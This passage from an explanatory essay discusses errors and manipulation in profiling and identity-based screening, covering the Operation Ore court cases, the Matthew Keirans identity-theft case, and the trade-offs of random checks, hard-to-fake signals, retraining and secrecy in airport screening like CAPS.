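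The Court of Appeal considered this theory in *O'Shea v R* (2010), in which a man convicted in 2005 argued that a dishonest website operator had used his card. Experts for both sides agreed that the records of one Landslide site showed signs of fraud, but the records of the other sites showed no similar activity. The judges upheld the conviction. The passwords in his entries resembled others he had used, the connections came through his own internet provider, and Landslide had sent confirmations to his email address. He had also made a note on a card statement listing two of the charges without disputing them, although he had complained about wrong charges before.

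After the ruling, the police officer responsible for child protection policy said it closed the matter, but the man's solicitor still called the operation "seriously flawed" (The Register, 2010). The judges had said they were deciding only whether one conviction was safe.

Another suspect said that he hadn't made the payments, although his cards, email address and password had all been used on Landslide in 1999. The police found a few illegal images on a computer he had once owned, but they were in temporary files, where a browser can store pop-up pictures that the user never asked for. Prosecutors offered no evidence, and a court acquitted him in 2005. In *Clifford v The Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Constabulary* (2011), the High Court awarded him £20,000 for malicious prosecution, because a detective had brought the charges over the images without any evidence that the suspect knew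 about them. The award didn't depend on whether a thief had used his cards.

In both cases, Landslide's records contained a card, an email address and a password that pointed to the suspect. The cases differed in the evidence from outside those records, such as the note on the card statement. Nobody has established how many of the other names on the list belonged to fraud victims, so Operation Ore has no known error rate.

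In a much clearer case from the United States, Matthew Keirans, a hospital administrator, lived under another man's name for about three decades. When his victim tried to reclaim it, Keirans made false reports to the police and prosecutors in Los Angeles, and they charged the victim with identity theft. According to the Department of Justice, the victim spent 428 days in jail and 147 days in a mental hospital. In 2021 the victim pleaded no contest in exchange for his release, and the court ordered him to use only his "true name, Matthew Keirans".

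The victim kept trying, and in January 2023 he contacted the security department of the Iowa hospital where Keirans worked. The hospital referred the matter to the local police, and a detective proved the victim's identity by comparing his DNA with his father's. Keirans had used the name for so long that ordinary paperwork identified him as its owner, much as fifty location readings from a phone would all be attributed to whoever owns the contract. A federal court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

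### The price of each defence

With random checks, nobody can be sure of getting through, and being picked isn't evidence against anybody. But random checks make no use of most of what an agency knows. In the airport model, replacing CAPS entirely with random selection would catch 11 to 38 percentage points fewer of the attackers who never test the system. Choosing half of the close searches by score and half at random would catch only one or two points fewer of those attackers, and one point more of a group that does test it.

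Another defence is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. A terrorist can easily buy a return ticket instead of a one-way ticket, but he still has to bring the bomb. DNA was also hard for Keirans to fake. These signals usually require a more intrusive check, such as searching every passenger's bags or taking a DNA sample. They also tend to appear late, when the target is already at the airport, so they are of little use for finding plotters in a database months earlier.

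Regularly retraining a system makes old test flights unreliable, because a group member who passed last year's profile may not pass this year's. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought the CAPS profile probably stayed the same for long periods, since the Justice Department reviewed it only periodically. Frequent changes would make it harder to conduct legal reviews of the profile or measure its error rate. If an adversary's records end up in the new training data, he can also use them to make the next version worse.

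Agencies most often guard against manipulation by keeping their criteria secret. Secrecy stops targets from reading the rules and avoiding them, but it can't stop them from testing the system, and it can leave weaknesses undiscovered. According to UC San Diego, researchers who bought a surplus airport body scanner on eBay found blind spots, although the government had tested the machine in secret. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, called for "rigorous, public, independent testing."

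Passengers could tell that CAPS had flagged them because the searches were visible, so Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested hiding the flag. Airports could, for example, scan a flagged passenger's checked luggage with a better machine out of sight. This secrecy does little harm in a baggage scan, because a scan that finds nothing doesn't affect the passenger. It does much more harm when a flag leads to a refusal, a police file or an air strike.

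The visible searches that help a terrorist group also help people whom the system has wrongly flagged. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe how airport staff repeatedly unpacked the bags of Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft software architect. He worked out that a label from the airline marked him for special treatment, and he wrote about it in a magazine. If staff had checked his bags out of his sight, he would have had nothing to complain about, but he also couldn't have corrected a mistake in his record. Sergio Ramirez could sue over his false terrorist alert only because a car dealer told him about it, and Bilal Abdul Kareem lost his case because the government kept its reasons secret.

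An agency could wait some months, until it had changed its criteria, before telling people it had flagged them. An attacker would learn little from that, but a person refused a visa or a job in the meantime would get the explanation too late to prevent the harm.
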